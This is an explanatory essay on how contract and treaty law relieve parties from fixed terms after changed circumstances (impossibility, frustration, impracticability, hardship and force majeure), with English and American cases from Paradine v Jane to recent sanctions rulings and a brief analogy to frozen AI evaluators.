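# Relief from fixed terms when circumstances change: impossibility, frustration, hardship and the case of a frozen AI evaluator

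## Why fixed terms bind, and what kinds of relief exist

Contract law and the law of treaties both start from the rule that people and states must keep to the terms they agreed. Both also make exceptions when later events change the situation enough. For example, a concert hall may burn down before the concert, or a currency may lose most of its value halfway through a long supply contract. Courts and legislators have developed several kinds of relief for such cases, under names that vary from country to country (impossibility, frustration, hardship, force majeure). Rapsomanikis (1980), in *Frustration of Contract in International Trade Law and Comparative Law*, finds basically one problem under all these names, which is whether a court should let the parties depart from their terms, and if so, whether by adjusting, postponing or ending the contract.

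The starting rule is that agreements must be kept, which lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda*. Under Article 1.3 of the Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a set of model rules from the intergovernmental institute UNIDROIT (2016), the parties to a valid contract can change or end it only as its terms allow, by a new agreement, or through the exceptions in the Principles. A treaty in force binds its member states in the same way.

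Parties fix terms in advance so that they can plan. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6 Section 2*, the official commentary on hardship, gives the example of a forwarding agent (a business that arranges transport for others) that signs a two-year contract with a carrier at a fixed rate. With the rate settled, the agent can quote prices to its own customers. Another reason is reliance, meaning what a party spends because it trusts the promise. The concert promoters in *Taylor v. Caldwell*, an English case of 1863, sued to recover what they had spent on printing and advertising before the hall they had hired burned down.

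Spending of that sort also weakens the spender's bargaining position. A carrier who knows that the agent has already sold two years of shipping could demand a higher rate at the worst moment, and the agent would probably pay. Fixed terms make that threat much weaker, because a carrier who walks away owes damages. In UNIDROIT's example, the carrier asks for five per cent more after a political crisis raises the price of fuel, and it gets no increase. Even a party that asks to renegotiate because of hardship must normally keep performing in the meantime, and UNIDROIT gives the risk of abuse as one reason.

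### The tenant and the army

English lawyers trace the strict version of the rule to *Paradine v. Jane*, a King's Bench decision of 1647. Paradine had leased land to Jane for a term of years and sued him for three years' unpaid rent. Jane answered that Prince Rupert, a German prince leading a hostile army during the English Civil War, had driven him off the land and kept him out, so he could not profit from it. The judges held that he owed the rent anyway. Two of their reasons were technical. Jane's plea left one quarter's rent unexplained, and he had not claimed that all the soldiers were foreigners, so he might have sued the English ones.

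The reason that lasted depends on whether the law imposed a duty or a person promised to perform it. The law excuses a person from a duty it imposed if he cannot perform it, is not at fault and has nobody else to recover from. A tenant is therefore not liable if a storm or an enemy destroys the house. But a tenant who has *promised* to repair the house must do so even after lightning burns it down, because "he might have provided against it by his contract". The judges thought rent was a promised duty. They also thought it fair that a tenant who keeps the windfall in a good year should bear the loss in a bad one.

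The facts of the case are narrower than the rule that later lawyers drew from it. Jane could still perform his side of the contract by paying, but the army had taken away what he was paying for. The judges' wording covers much more than rent, though, and Rapsomanikis treats the case as the root of absolute liability in England, which American courts adopted in the nineteenth century. Puelinckx (1986), in *Frustration, Hardship, Force Majeure, Imprévision, Wegfall der Geschäftsgrundlage, Unmöglichkeit, Changed Circumstances*, suggests that the rule may explain why English and American contracts are so long. Lawyers have to write in any protection that judges will not add later.

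### Where the event falls in time

Relief for changed circumstances depends on the order of events, and the burnt music hall gives a clean set of dates:

formation (27 May 1861) → supervening event (fire, 11 June) → performance due (four concert days, 17 June to 19 August)

Formation is when the parties make the agreement and its terms become binding. A supervening event happens after formation and before performance is complete. If the event is a fire, for example, the case would be legally different had the fire happened outside that period or not at all.

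If the hall had burned down on 20 May and neither side had heard, the case would have been one of mistake, which UNIDROIT defines as a false assumption about facts or law that already existed at formation. A party who avoids a contract for mistake undoes it retroactively, and each side can reclaim what it supplied, whereas relief for a supervening event generally takes effect going forward. But UNIDROIT's hardship article also covers events that become known to the disadvantaged party only after formation, so a fire that nobody had heard of might count as both mistake and hardship.

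If there had been no fire and the owners had simply locked the doors on 17 June, they would have been in breach. The concert would have been lost either way, and UNIDROIT uses one term, "non-performance", for every failure to perform, including late or defective performance. But the consequences differ, because the injured party gets damages unless the law excuses the failure. So in practice, a claim for relief is often a defence to a claim for damages.

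Ordinary interpretation settles what the terms meant all along. The owners had promised aquatic sports on the lake "weather permitting", and a quarrel over whether drizzle counts would need no doctrine of changed circumstances, only a view of what the parties intended or what reasonable people in their position would have meant. The owners' lawyer tried to win the real case in this way. The agreement ended with the words "God's will permitting", and he argued that they governed the whole of it. The court did not take that route. It found that the parties had made no express provision for such a disaster, and then implied a condition that excused them both, which looks a good deal like interpretation by another name. (An older tradition, the *clausula rebus sic stantibus*, reads a tacit condition of unchanged circumstances into every promise.)

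The date of formation also matters because it determines what the parties could have known. In a note on the COVID-19 pandemic, UNIDROIT (2020) groups contracts by whether they were made before 31 December 2019, in the weeks when news of the virus was spreading, during the state of emergency or after it. The same lockdown might excuse a seller who signed in the autumn of 2019 but not one who signed the following April.

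### The forms of relief

Impossibility is the narrowest ground for relief. It applies when the promisor can no longer perform at all, as when the hall he hired out has burned down, or can no longer perform lawfully.

Impracticability is an American doctrine for performance that is still possible but has become extremely and unexpectedly burdensome. A gravel seller might invoke it if an unexpected flood submerged his pit and he could extract the gravel only at many times the normal cost. According to *Impracticability (Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions)*, a practitioners' chapter, many American courts at first required strict impossibility and later adopted the looser standard. It is hard to say how much looser that standard is. Rapsomanikis quotes the formula "extreme and unreasonable difficulty, expense, injury or loss" and complains that the main American codifications never properly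 clarify it.

In frustration of purpose, both sides can still perform the contract, but their shared reason for making it has gone. For example, a man rents a room for one day to watch a coronation procession, and the organisers cancel it. English lawyers call both this and impossibility "frustration", which in English law always ends the contract.

Hardship means that performance is possible, but events have fundamentally upset the balance of the bargain by sharply raising one side's costs or sharply reducing the value of what it receives. In one of UNIDROIT's examples, a company agrees to store another's waste for four years at a fixed price per ton, and after two years the government prescribes prices ten times higher. The storage company can invoke hardship, but only for the remaining two years.

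*Force Majeure and Hardship under General Contract Principles* (Brunner, 2009) defines force majeure, a French term for irresistible force, as an impediment outside a party's control whose risk that party did not assume. It is a general rule in French law. Puelinckx points out that it is not part of the English common law tradition, so parties to English contracts write it in. A force majeure clause excuses or suspends performance when events it lists or describes prevent that performance. For example, if a lockdown prevents deliveries, a manufacturer whose clause lists epidemics can suspend them and owe nothing for the delay.

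A hardship clause obliges the parties to renegotiate when a defined change makes performance excessively onerous. Puelinckx reproduces one from the Ekofisk natural gas contract. It let a party call the other to a meeting about the price if events outside its control had caused its yearly costs to exceed its yearly proceeds for the foreseeable future.

| Form of relief | What has changed | Usual result |
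|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | The promisor cannot perform, or cannot do so lawfully | Discharge |
| Impracticability | Performance has become extremely burdensome | Discharge, or suspension if the trouble is temporary |
| Frustration of purpose | The shared reason for the contract has gone | Discharge; in American law, suspension if the trouble is temporary |
| Hardship | The balance between what each side gives and gets | Renegotiation, then adaptation or discharge by a court |
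| Force majeure clause | A listed or described event prevents performance | Suspension, or discharge if the clause allows it |
| Hardship clause | A defined change has made performance excessively onerous | Renegotiation, aimed at adaptation |

Discharge ends the parties' remaining obligations, and neither is liable for not performing them. Suspension pauses the obligations while the obstacle lasts. The law firm Seyfarth points clients to such a rule in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. Under that rule, temporary impracticability or frustration suspends a duty without discharging it, unless performing afterwards would be materially more burdensome. Adaptation keeps the agreement going on revised terms, which the parties negotiate or a court sets.

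Which kind of relief a party gets can depend more on the country than on the event. In 1986, Puelinckx discussed an English case about a chartered ship that needed long repairs before it could sail. The English judges treated the contract as discharged because a voyage so much later would have been a different venture from the one the parties had agreed. Puelinckx expected that a French judge would probably have suspended the contract and a German judge would probably have adapted it. French civil courts used to refuse to revise contracts, but France has since recognised hardship by statute, according to the CISG Advisory Council's *Hardship under the CISG*, an opinion on the United Nations sales convention.

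UNIDROIT accepts that the same facts may amount to both force majeure and hardship, in which case the party in trouble can choose which to invoke. A party that only wants its failure to perform excused will invoke force majeure, and one that wants to continue the contract on better terms will invoke hardship.

### Who carries the risk

None of this relief is available to a party that took on the risk in question, meaning that the contract, expressly or by implication, makes that party bear the loss if the event occurs. In UNIDROIT's plainest example, an insurer covers ships against war and then asks for a higher premium because wars have broken out in three countries at once. It has no claim because it agreed to bear the risk of war. An oil supplier also has no claim if he fixes a price for five years despite acute tension in the region and a war then drives the price up, because he could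 reasonably have taken that into account.

A contract term that provides for changed circumstances may cover fewer changes than it seems to. Suppose a construction company agrees to build a plant for a lump sum, with a clause that adjusts the price for changes in the cost of materials and labour. If a devaluation makes imported machinery more expensive, the company has no right to renegotiate, because the clause already deals with rising costs. On UNIDROIT's view, new safety regulations would give the company that right if the clause did not cover them.

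The hard cases are those in which the contract is silent, and *Paradine* and *Taylor* treat them differently. The judges of 1647 held that the promisor carried the risk, since he could have written an exception and had not. Puelinckx makes a similar point about shipowners who sought relief after the Suez Canal closed, writing that a judge is "not a Godfather for poor contract lawyers". The court in 1863 kept the strict rule for absolute promises, but it implied an exception where both sides had assumed that some particular thing would continue to exist. It reasoned that people who had thought of the fire would in general have agreed to one. Much therefore depends on whether one believes that the parties could have foreseen the event and provided for it with reasonable effort. That is easier to believe of fuel prices than of a fire that, as the court remarked, neither side had in mind.

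A similar difficulty arises where there is no contract. Developers of AI systems may score a system's conduct with a frozen evaluator: a reward model (a program trained to predict how people would rate an answer), a test suite, a rubric or an AI judge that they fix before the conduct occurs. Their reasons resemble a merchant's. Scores from different months stay comparable, and neither the developers nor the model being evaluated can change the standard after seeing the result. But circumstances can change before the scoring, so that the evaluator no longer fits what it judges. Unless someone has provided for that, the old standard still applies, just as Jane still owed his rent. The evaluated model never agreed to anything, so contract doctrine does not apply, but the developers still have to settle which changes justify reopening the standard and who may ask for it.

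## When performance becomes impossible or ruinously costly

*Taylor v. Caldwell*, which arose from the fire at the Surrey Music Hall, kept the strict rule of *Paradine v. Jane*. Giving the court's judgment, Mr Justice Blackburn first restated the rule that an absolute promise binds even if an accident has made performance "unexpectedly burthensome or even impossible". He then held that the rule covers only unconditional promises, and that a court may find an implied condition even where the words state none.

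The condition he found was narrow. It excuses a promisor only if all of these are true:

- Both parties must have known from the start that nobody could perform the contract unless some particular thing still existed when the time came.
- The promisor did not guarantee, expressly or by implication, that the thing would exist.
- The thing perished before any breach.
- The promisor was not at fault.

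The hall met every requirement, so the court excused both sides. The promoters did not have to pay the agreed £100 for each of the four days, and the owners did not have to supply the hall, the military band, the fireworks or the tightrope walkers. But the promoters did not get back what they had spent on advertising, because the excuse ended both sides' obligations without shifting losses they had already suffered.

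Blackburn took the principle from Roman law. In the Digest, a sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing, someone promises to hand over a slave named Stichus on a fixed day. If Stichus dies before that day, the promisor owes nothing. Under another passage, the promisor stays liable if he killed the slave or ignored an earlier demand to hand him over. Blackburn also relied on Robert-Joseph Pothier, an eighteenth-century French jurist, who wrote that someone who owes a particular thing is released if it perishes before he is late and without his act or neglect, unless he has accepted that risk.

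Blackburn admitted that Roman law had no authority in an English court, so he collected English cases consistent with the same principle. If an author dies before finishing a book, his executors do not have to finish it. A father who guarantees seven years of an apprentice's service is not liable if the boy dies in the third year. A man who had promised to return a horse owed nothing when it fell ill and died, but a ferryman had to pay for a horse that drowned because he had overloaded the boat.

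In each of these cases, performance depended on one person or one thing, so the exception is narrow. Someone who promises a hundred barrels of turpentine from no particular source is not excused if his own stock perishes, because he can buy more, though perhaps at a high price. *Taylor* does not excuse a promisor merely because performance has become expensive.

### Seventy-eight houses in Fareham

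The House of Lords considered a claim about expense in *Davis Contractors Ltd. v. Fareham Urban District Council* (1956). In 1946 a building firm agreed to build 78 houses for a council in the south of England within eight months. Skilled labour, bricks and timber were scarce after the war, a long frost stopped work in the winter, and the firm took 22 months to finish.

The contract price was £92,425, and the council paid £94,424 after the increases that the contract allowed. The houses cost the firm £115,233 to build, leaving it about £20,800 short, or 22 per cent of what it had received. The firm's lawyer put the usual profit on building contracts at around five per cent, so the shortfall was more than four times a normal profit. An arbitrator found that the firm was to blame for some of the overrun and awarded it a further £17,258.

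The contract fixed the price, so the firm could not get that money under it. It argued instead that the contract had ended at some point during the work, so that it had built the remaining houses without an agreed price and could claim a reasonable one (*quantum meruit*). The council conceded that it would owe the extra sum if the contract had ended. The firm was therefore using a doctrine that ends contracts to seek what was really a price rise, after it had finished the job and without ever having threatened to leave the site.

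That argument had a problem with timing. Frustration ends a contract automatically and at once, so it must happen at a particular moment. The Lords asked the firm's lawyers when the contract had ended, and they could not name a time. Lord Morton thought this answer was honest and showed the weakness of the case. Lord Reid could find no moment at which the firm could have told the council that the old contract was over and that the firm would continue only under a new one.

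The allocation of risk also counted against the firm. A letter sent with its original tender had made the offer subject to adequate supplies of labour and materials, but the formal agreement, reached after negotiation, left that condition out. Lord Radcliffe concluded that the possibility of a shortage "was before their eyes" and that the parties could have provided for it. The contract did adjust the price for changes in wages and the cost of some materials, and it let the council allow extra time for certain delays without paying more. Lord Somervell repeated an earlier judge's remark that most contracts for future performance are a form of commercial insurance, in which one side or the other bears the risk of every event.

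The arbitrator had reasoned that both sides contracted on the "footing" that there would be enough workers, and that this was no longer the case. Lord Radcliffe answered that when one party asks for completion in eight months and the other agrees, each naturally assumes that it can be done. Parties to most contracts make similar assumptions, so if a mistaken one were enough to justify relief, very few fixed prices would be binding.

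Courts still use Lord Radcliffe's test from *Davis Contractors v Fareham UDC*. Frustration occurs when, without either party's default, a contractual obligation has become incapable of being performed, because the new circumstances would make performance "a thing radically different from that which was undertaken by the contract". He added a line adapted from Virgil, *non haec in foedera veni*, which he translated as "It was not this that I promised to do." Hardship, inconvenience and loss of money are not enough by themselves, because the obligation itself has to change. The firm at Fareham built the 78 houses it had promised. Lord Reid said the job had become more onerous but had not become "a job of a different kind".

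The firm's lawyers suggested that nobody would hold a builder to an eight-month contract that was going to take five years. Lord Reid accepted that a delay might be so different from anything the parties had contemplated that it would end a contract, but he did not say how long a delay would have changed the kind of job.

### Five theories of what the court is doing

The Lords in *Davis* agreed on the result but disagreed about why a court may end a contract. Mr Justice Marcus Smith set out five rival explanations in the High Court's *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), a dispute over whether Brexit had ended a European agency's lease in London.

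Under the implied term theory, which descends from *Taylor*, the court asks what the parties would have said if a bystander had raised the event while they were making the agreement. If both would have replied that of course the contract would then be over, the court treats that as one of its terms. But the event is by definition something the parties did not anticipate, so nobody knows what they would have said. Lord Hailsham admitted that he had "not the least idea" in *National Carriers v. Panalpina*, a 1981 House of Lords case about a warehouse lease. In *Davis*, Lord Reid borrowed the example of a tiger that escapes from a travelling menagerie and keeps a milkgirl at home. The law may well excuse the milkman, but it would be odd to say that the milk contract had always included the unwritten words "tiger days excepted". Lord Reid also agreed with an earlier judge that real parties, had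 they thought of the event, would probably have haggled over reservations and compensation.

Another theory rests on total failure of consideration, meaning that a party has received nothing of what it bargained for. This fits the case of a hall that burns down before the first concert. But in many, perhaps most, later cases the parties had already performed part of the contract, so each had received something. A party can also receive nothing without any supervening event, for example if the hall's owner locks the doors. A court needs to know which events end a contract, and the theory leaves that open.

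Some judges have asked whether the event destroyed the foundation of the contract, or the common "adventure". Marcus Smith thought this was attractively phrased but had no clear meaning, since somebody still has to decide what the foundation was. In *Davis*, for example, the arbitrator decided that the footing of the contract had gone, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords decided on the same facts that it had not.

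Lord Reid preferred the construction theory, under which the court reads the terms in light of the circumstances in which the parties agreed them and decides whether they extend to the new situation. If they do not, the contract ends. The court need not imagine what the parties would have said to each other, and it respects any allocation of risk in the contract. Marcus Smith objects that interpretation cannot always settle the question. A long and careful contract may have no term that deals with an event, and even a contract that appears to cover everything may be "defeated by the truly unforeseen".

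The remaining theory is Lord Radcliffe's radical difference. The court still interprets the contract to work out what each side undertook, then compares that with what performance would now involve. Marcus Smith prefers this approach because interpretation does not have to settle the outcome alone. Lord Roskill, who had also endorsed it in the 1981 case, saw little difference between it and construction. Marcus Smith agreed that the two will often lead to the same result, but he thought they differ when an event is extreme and unforeseeable.

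"Radically" is a matter of degree, just as "fundamental" is, and Lord Radcliffe admitted that a court must often act on a general impression. But his test makes clear that the court compares the performance promised with the performance now required, not the cost of each. Lord Simon's 1981 formula, which Marcus Smith quotes alongside Lord Radcliffe's, requires a change in the nature of the parties' rights or obligations and "not merely the expense or onerousness" of them, so under it a higher cost is not enough on its own.

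### When the law forbids performance

A new law can prevent performance as completely as a fire can. Many English disputes about this since 2022 have concerned sanctions on Russia. The High Court's 2026 decision in *GTLK Malta Four v. Pola Maritime* shows how hard it is for a sanctions order to end a contract.

According to a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *High Court Finds Sanctions Did Not Frustrate Financing Arrangement* (2026), a Maltese company, GTLK Malta, leased seven ships to a Cypriot company, Pola Logistics, for ten years each. The leases were really loans. GTLK Malta paid for the ships, and Pola Logistics made quarterly payments in dollars, which other companies guaranteed, and could buy the ships at the end. GTLK Malta's ultimate owner was a Russian state transport business, which the EU, the UK and the US placed under sanctions between April and August 2022.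 Pola Logistics stopped paying immediately and in September purported to terminate the leases, arguing among other things that the sanctions had frustrated them. GTLK Malta eventually demanded the money from the guarantors.

The guarantors lost without a full trial. The leases contained what financiers call a "hell or high water" clause, which made the duty to pay "absolute irrespective of any contingency whatsoever", including the unavailability of the ships. The guarantors argued that the clause did not mention sanctions and could not apply to events that ended the lease altogether. The court replied that the wording was as broad as it could be, and that the definition of sanctions elsewhere in the leases allowed for sanctions on the owner. The parties had therefore given the whole risk to Pola Logistics. This made sense if GTLK Malta was in substance a lender, since a borrower who buys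 a car with a bank loan still owes the bank if he can no longer drive it.

The guarantees covered any loss that GTLK Malta suffered because an obligation under the leases was unenforceable, invalid or illegal. The guarantors would therefore have had to pay even if sanctions had ended every lease.

The court also considered whether the sanctions would have frustrated the leases if nobody had allocated the risk, and the guarantors lost on that point too. Under the *Davis* test, an event must radically change the parties' bargain, not merely impede performance.

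The note also distinguishes whether a party may refuse a payment because it is illegal from whether the contract is over. The first question depends on which country's law forbids the payment. According to Reed Smith's *English court confirms certain sanctions clauses can manage* (2019), English courts excuse performance because of foreign law only if that law governs the contract or is the law of the place of performance. The second half of the rule is named after *Ralli Bros*, a 1920 case about a cargo of jute. The charterers had agreed to pay part of the freight in Barcelona, and a Spanish decree then capped freight on jute below the agreed rate. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce payment above the cap.

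A party that only fears a foreign government's reaction may have no excuse at common law. In the dispute that Reed Smith discusses, a London bank withheld interest from a lender because it risked American "secondary" sanctions, which the United States can impose on foreigners who deal with its targets. The bank had to rely on a term in the loan agreement that covered payments withheld to comply with mandatory law. *English High Court Comments On The Jurisdictional Scope* (Cogman, Meakin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a British broker did not breach its contract when it refused to return funds to a client in the United Arab Emirates that was under American sanctions. The court considered the *Ralli Bros* principle in that case too.

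Even where the law does forbid payment, the obligation may only be suspended until payment becomes lawful, with the rest of the contract intact. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives two examples, including the Court of Appeal's 2024 decision in *Celestial Aviation v. UniCredit*. Suspension suits sanctions better than discharge because governments lift sanctions and grant licences, and discharge would let a debtor escape a ten-year debt because of a ban that might last two years. Suspension would not help when a hall burns down before a concert, because the hall cannot be rebuilt in time.

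### The American standard

The usual starting point for the American doctrine of impracticability is *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1916. Contractors building a bridge in Pasadena had agreed to take all the earth and gravel they needed from the plaintiff's land, mostly at five cents a cubic yard. They needed about 101,000 cubic yards but took only about 50,000 and bought the rest elsewhere, because the gravel left on the land lay below the water level. They could have dug it out with a steam dredger and dried it, at ten or twelve times the usual cost. The court excused them. It reasoned that something is legally impossible when it is not practicable, and not practicable when it can be done only at an excessive and unreasonable cost.

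Two later texts turned that idea into a general rule. Under section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial law that nearly every state has adopted, a seller of goods who fails to deliver is not in breach if an event has made performance impracticable and the parties contracted on the basic assumption that it would not occur. Complying in good faith with a government order has the same effect. A seller who can still supply part of the goods must divide them fairly among its customers and tell them what to expect. Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts extends the principle to contracts of all kinds. It adds that the party claiming relief must not be at fault, and that the contract's language or the circumstances may indicate that the party is still bound.

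These rules look much more generous than Lord Radcliffe's, but an English judge could accept most of the official comment on section 2-615. Under the comment, higher cost does not excuse a seller unless an unforeseen contingency caused it and altered "the essential nature of the performance". A rise or collapse in the market is not enough, because fixed-price contracts exist to protect people from such changes.

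### One canal, two courts

The two systems can be compared on nearly identical facts. In November 1956, during the Suez war, Egypt blocked the canal with sunken ships, and vessels sailing to or from the Indian Ocean had to go round the Cape of Good Hope. Some shipowners sued for the extra cost.

In *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966), a shipping company had agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for $305,843. Its ship was already at sea when the Suez Canal closed, so it went round the Cape of Good Hope. The detour added about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage and cost a further $43,972, or 14 per cent of the price. Judge Skelly Wright, of the federal appeals court in Washington, asked whether something unexpected had happened, whether agreement or custom had put that risk on either side, and whether the event had made performance commercially impracticable. The company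 passed the first two tests, though he had doubts about the second because everyone knew in October 1956 that the region was tense. It failed the third because the ship and crew were fit for the longer route, the wheat was not harmed, and a shipowner is at least as able as its customer to insure against war.

Wright also noticed that the company, like the builders at Fareham, had accepted the full contract price and wanted the additional cost on top. He pointed out that if the contract had really ended, the company would be entitled to a reasonable price for the whole voyage, not the agreed price plus an extra.

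The House of Lords had decided *Tsakiroglou v. Noblee Thorl* five years earlier. Sellers had agreed in October 1956 to ship 300 tons of groundnuts from Port Sudan to Hamburg for £50 a ton, including freight and insurance. After the canal closed, they shipped nothing. The route round the Cape was about 11,100 miles instead of 4,400, and freight cost £15 a ton instead of £7.50. The Lords held the sellers liable because groundnuts don't spoil quickly, the buyers had not fixed an arrival date, and the contract did not specify a route, so shipping round the Cape was not radically different from shipping through the canal.

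American courts asked whether performance had become impracticable, English courts asked whether it had become radically different, and both refused relief. Mondaq's *Venture Global v Galp* likewise reports that courts in both countries rejected the Suez claims. The one English exception was the charter of a ship called the *Massalia*, which a High Court judge treated as frustrated. The Court of Appeal soon rejected his reasoning in a case about another ship, the *Eugenia*.

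Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When The Pipeline Breaks* (2026) describes how fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran strained shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and led to a wave of force majeure declarations. Companies whose contracts contain no suitable clause can rely only on frustration, and the Suez cases suggest that a longer and more expensive voyage is unlikely to be enough. They would have a stronger claim if their cargo could not leave the Gulf by any route.

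### A price written by a judge

*Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group* (1980) went much further than any of these. In 1967 Alcoa agreed to turn alumina belonging to Essex, a wire manufacturer, into molten aluminium for at least 16 years. The parties knew they could not forecast costs over such a period, so they used a price formula. Part of the price followed Alcoa's labour costs, and part followed a government index of wholesale industrial prices, which had closely tracked Alcoa's other costs. The formula also had a ceiling linked to the market price of aluminium.

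After 1973, oil prices and pollution controls drove up the cost of electricity, the main non-labour cost of making aluminium, much faster than the index rose. Alcoa was going to lose more than $60 million over the life of the contract. Meanwhile, Essex was buying metal far below the market price and reselling some of it.

Judge Hubert Teitelbaum, of the federal district court in Pittsburgh, granted relief on several grounds, including impracticability and a shared mistake about how well the index would work. He saw that ending the contract would only shift the windfall to Alcoa, which could then sell everything at the market price, so he rewrote the price instead. Alcoa would receive a price that gave it a profit of one cent a pound, or the original formula price if that was higher, but never more than the ceiling. One cent was the bottom of the range of profits the parties had expected in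 1967.

The reaction was mostly hostile. The parties settled while an appeal was pending, so no higher court ever ruled on the price, and other American courts have rarely followed the decision. Among scholars, Richard Speidel defended court-made adjustments in long-term contracts, while John Dawson attacked the decision, arguing that judges have neither the authority nor the skill to write new contracts for businesses. The criticism of skill seems weaker here than in most cases, because Teitelbaum had the parties' own estimates from 1967 and chose the least generous figure consistent with them. The criticism of authority is harder to answer, because Alcoa had chosen the index with expert help, and a court that steps in when an index fails makes every other index less certain.

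### How much is enough?

The cases above give a rough scale.

| Case | Extra cost | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| *Transatlantic* (US, 1966) | 14% of the contract price | No |
| *Tsakiroglou* (England, 1961) | Freight doubled, adding 15% of the sale price | No |
| *Davis* (England, 1956) | 22% more than the builder received | No |
| *Mineral Park* (US, 1916) | 10 to 12 times the usual cost | Yes |
| *Alcoa* (US, 1980) | A loss of more than $60 million over the contract | Yes, at a price set by the judge |

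American judges have given only hints about whether cost increases between 22 per cent and tenfold excuse performance. In *Publicker v. Union Carbide* (1975), a federal judge in Pennsylvania wrote that he knew of no case in which an increase of less than 100 per cent had been enough to excuse a seller. This does not mean that a doubling is enough, though lawyers often quote it as a threshold. The result also depends on which cost is measured. In *Tsakiroglou*, the freight doubled but the claim failed, partly because freight was a small share of the price.

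*Mineral Park* is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the water covering the gravel was already there when the parties signed, and neither side had allowed for it. On the definitions used in this area, that is closer to a mistake about existing facts than to a supervening event. So the most famous example of an enormous increase in cost does not quite show that a later increase of the same size would excuse performance. Section 261 and the Code suggest that it could, if it was caused by something both parties had assumed would not happen.

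English decisions in which cost alone frustrated a contract are hard to find. The nearest may be *Staffordshire Area Health Authority v. South Staffordshire Waterworks*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1978. A water company had promised in 1929 to supply a hospital "at all times hereafter" at seven old pence per thousand gallons, and by the 1970s the normal rate was more than fifteen times higher. Lord Denning would have held that the contract no longer applied after such inflation. The other two judges would not go that far, but they released the company by reading the agreement as one that either side could end on reasonable notice.

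## When the purpose of a contract disappears

The builders at Fareham and the shipowners at Suez asked for relief because their own obligations had become harder to perform. Sometimes the customer asks instead, pleading frustration of purpose because both sides can still perform but their shared reason for the contract has gone. In *Canary Wharf v. EMA*, the High Court quoted the textbook writer Guenter Treitel, who calls this the mirror image of impracticability. A supplier who pleads impracticability complains that performance costs too much, while a customer who pleads frustration of purpose complains that it is no longer useful to him. The customer needs a separate doctrine because he only has to pay, and paying rarely becomes impossible.

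A party can get relief only if both sides shared the purpose. If a man orders a wedding suit and the bride then leaves him, he must still pay the tailor, even if the tailor knew about the wedding. This rule is hard to apply because most sellers want only to be paid, so a court has to decide when a customer's reason for buying became part of the bargain.

### A flat on Pall Mall and a steamboat

Edward VII's coronation was planned for 26 June 1902, with processions in London on that day and the next. Two days before, the palace announced that the King was seriously ill, and the organisers postponed everything. Many people had already hired rooms, seats and boats for the occasion, and several of the resulting disputes reached the courts.

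The best-known case is the Court of Appeal's *Krell v. Henry* (1903). Paul Krell had gone abroad and left his solicitor to let his flat at 56A Pall Mall. C. S. Henry saw a notice at the flat offering windows to view the processions, and the housekeeper told him how good the view was. He agreed to pay £75 for the two days and sent a £25 deposit, with the rest due on 24 June. Henry and the solicitor settled the terms in two letters, which gave him the rooms by day but not at night and did not mention the coronation. After the postponement Henry refused to pay the remaining £50, and Krell sued him.

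Krell lost. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams started from *Taylor v. Caldwell*, where a hall had burned down, and held that the principle was not limited to the destruction of a physical thing. The foundation of a contract could also be a state of affairs that both parties assumed, and a court could look beyond the written terms to find it. He asked three questions:

- What, in all the circumstances, was the foundation of the contract?
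- Did the event prevent performance of the contract?
- Was the event one that the parties cannot reasonably have had in contemplation when they made the contract?

Vaughan Williams answered that the foundation of the contract was the procession passing the flat, that its absence prevented performance, and that neither side had contemplated a cancellation. The second answer looks odd because Krell could have handed over the rooms on both days. It makes sense only if one has already decided that he was selling a view, so nearly everything depends on the first question. The third answer is also open to challenge, because one line in either letter would have dealt with a postponement, and the judges in *Paradine v. Jane* would have held the omission against Henry. Vaughan Williams thought it hard to say that people who both base a contract on an event ought to have guarded against its not happening.

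In the other case, a Mr Hutton hired a steamship to take paying passengers from Herne Bay to Spithead, where the King was going to review the fleet. He paid a deposit of £50. The King fell ill, the review was cancelled, and Hutton refused to pay the balance. The Court of Appeal held that he owed it. Vaughan Williams, who gave a judgment in this case too, said the review was one of Hutton's purposes but not the foundation of the contract.

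### Why Henry won and Hutton lost

The simplest explanation is that the fleet was still there. *Swarb*'s summary of *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* gives this reason for the result. Passengers could still cruise around the warships, whereas anyone at Krell's window would have seen an ordinary day's traffic. The difference is real, but it leaves open how much of the contract's purpose must remain before the customer has to pay.

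The written terms cannot explain why Henry got relief and Hutton did not, because they suggest the opposite result. According to LawTeacher's *Herne Bay Steam Boat Co v Hutton* (2018), the parties agreed in writing that the ship was for viewing the naval review and for a day's cruise around the fleet. Henry's letters did not mention any procession.

Another explanation is that Hutton was running a business. He hoped to sell tickets at a profit, and the Court of Appeal treated the venture and its risks as his alone. But Krell was also trying to profit from the coronation. If Henry had planned to sell places at the windows, the rooms' value would have depended just as much on the procession, and it is not obvious that he should have lost.

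Krell's lawyers argued that if Henry did not have to pay for the flat, a man who hired a cab to Epsom on Derby day, at the high price of £10, would not have to pay if the race were cancelled. Vaughan Williams disagreed, because the cab had no special qualities that suited it to the Derby and any other would have done as well. He said the passenger could also still have insisted on the ride, since his reasons for going did not concern the driver, whereas Henry could not have insisted on having the rooms if the King had died. That last argument is somewhat circular, since Henry's right to the rooms depended on whether the contract was over, which was the point in dispute.

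Mr Justice Marcus Smith offered a better test in *Canary Wharf v. EMA*. He asked whether the customer would still have a complaint if the price were adjusted to the new market conditions. The passenger who paid £10 because of race-day demand would be content with an ordinary fare, especially if he was really going to visit a relative in Epsom. Hutton would be content with a cheaper boat. Both had made bargains that turned out badly. Henry would still have had no procession to watch, however much Krell reduced the rent. Marcus Smith added that a hotel room at a special coronation rate would have been different from Krell's rooms, because the hotel is selling a night's lodging at a price that rises with demand.

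The best evidence that Krell was selling a view is the notice in the window and the fact that, under the letters, Henry had the flat only during the day. Those hours suit spectators and hardly anybody else, which weakens the objection that Henry too would have taken the flat if it had been cheap enough. On this reading *Krell* is a narrow decision, because few contracts are useful for only one event.

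### The American elements

American courts often start from section 265 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. A party's remaining duties end if the following conditions are met:

- An event after formation has substantially frustrated that party's principal purpose.
- The party was not at fault.
- Both sides made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not occur.
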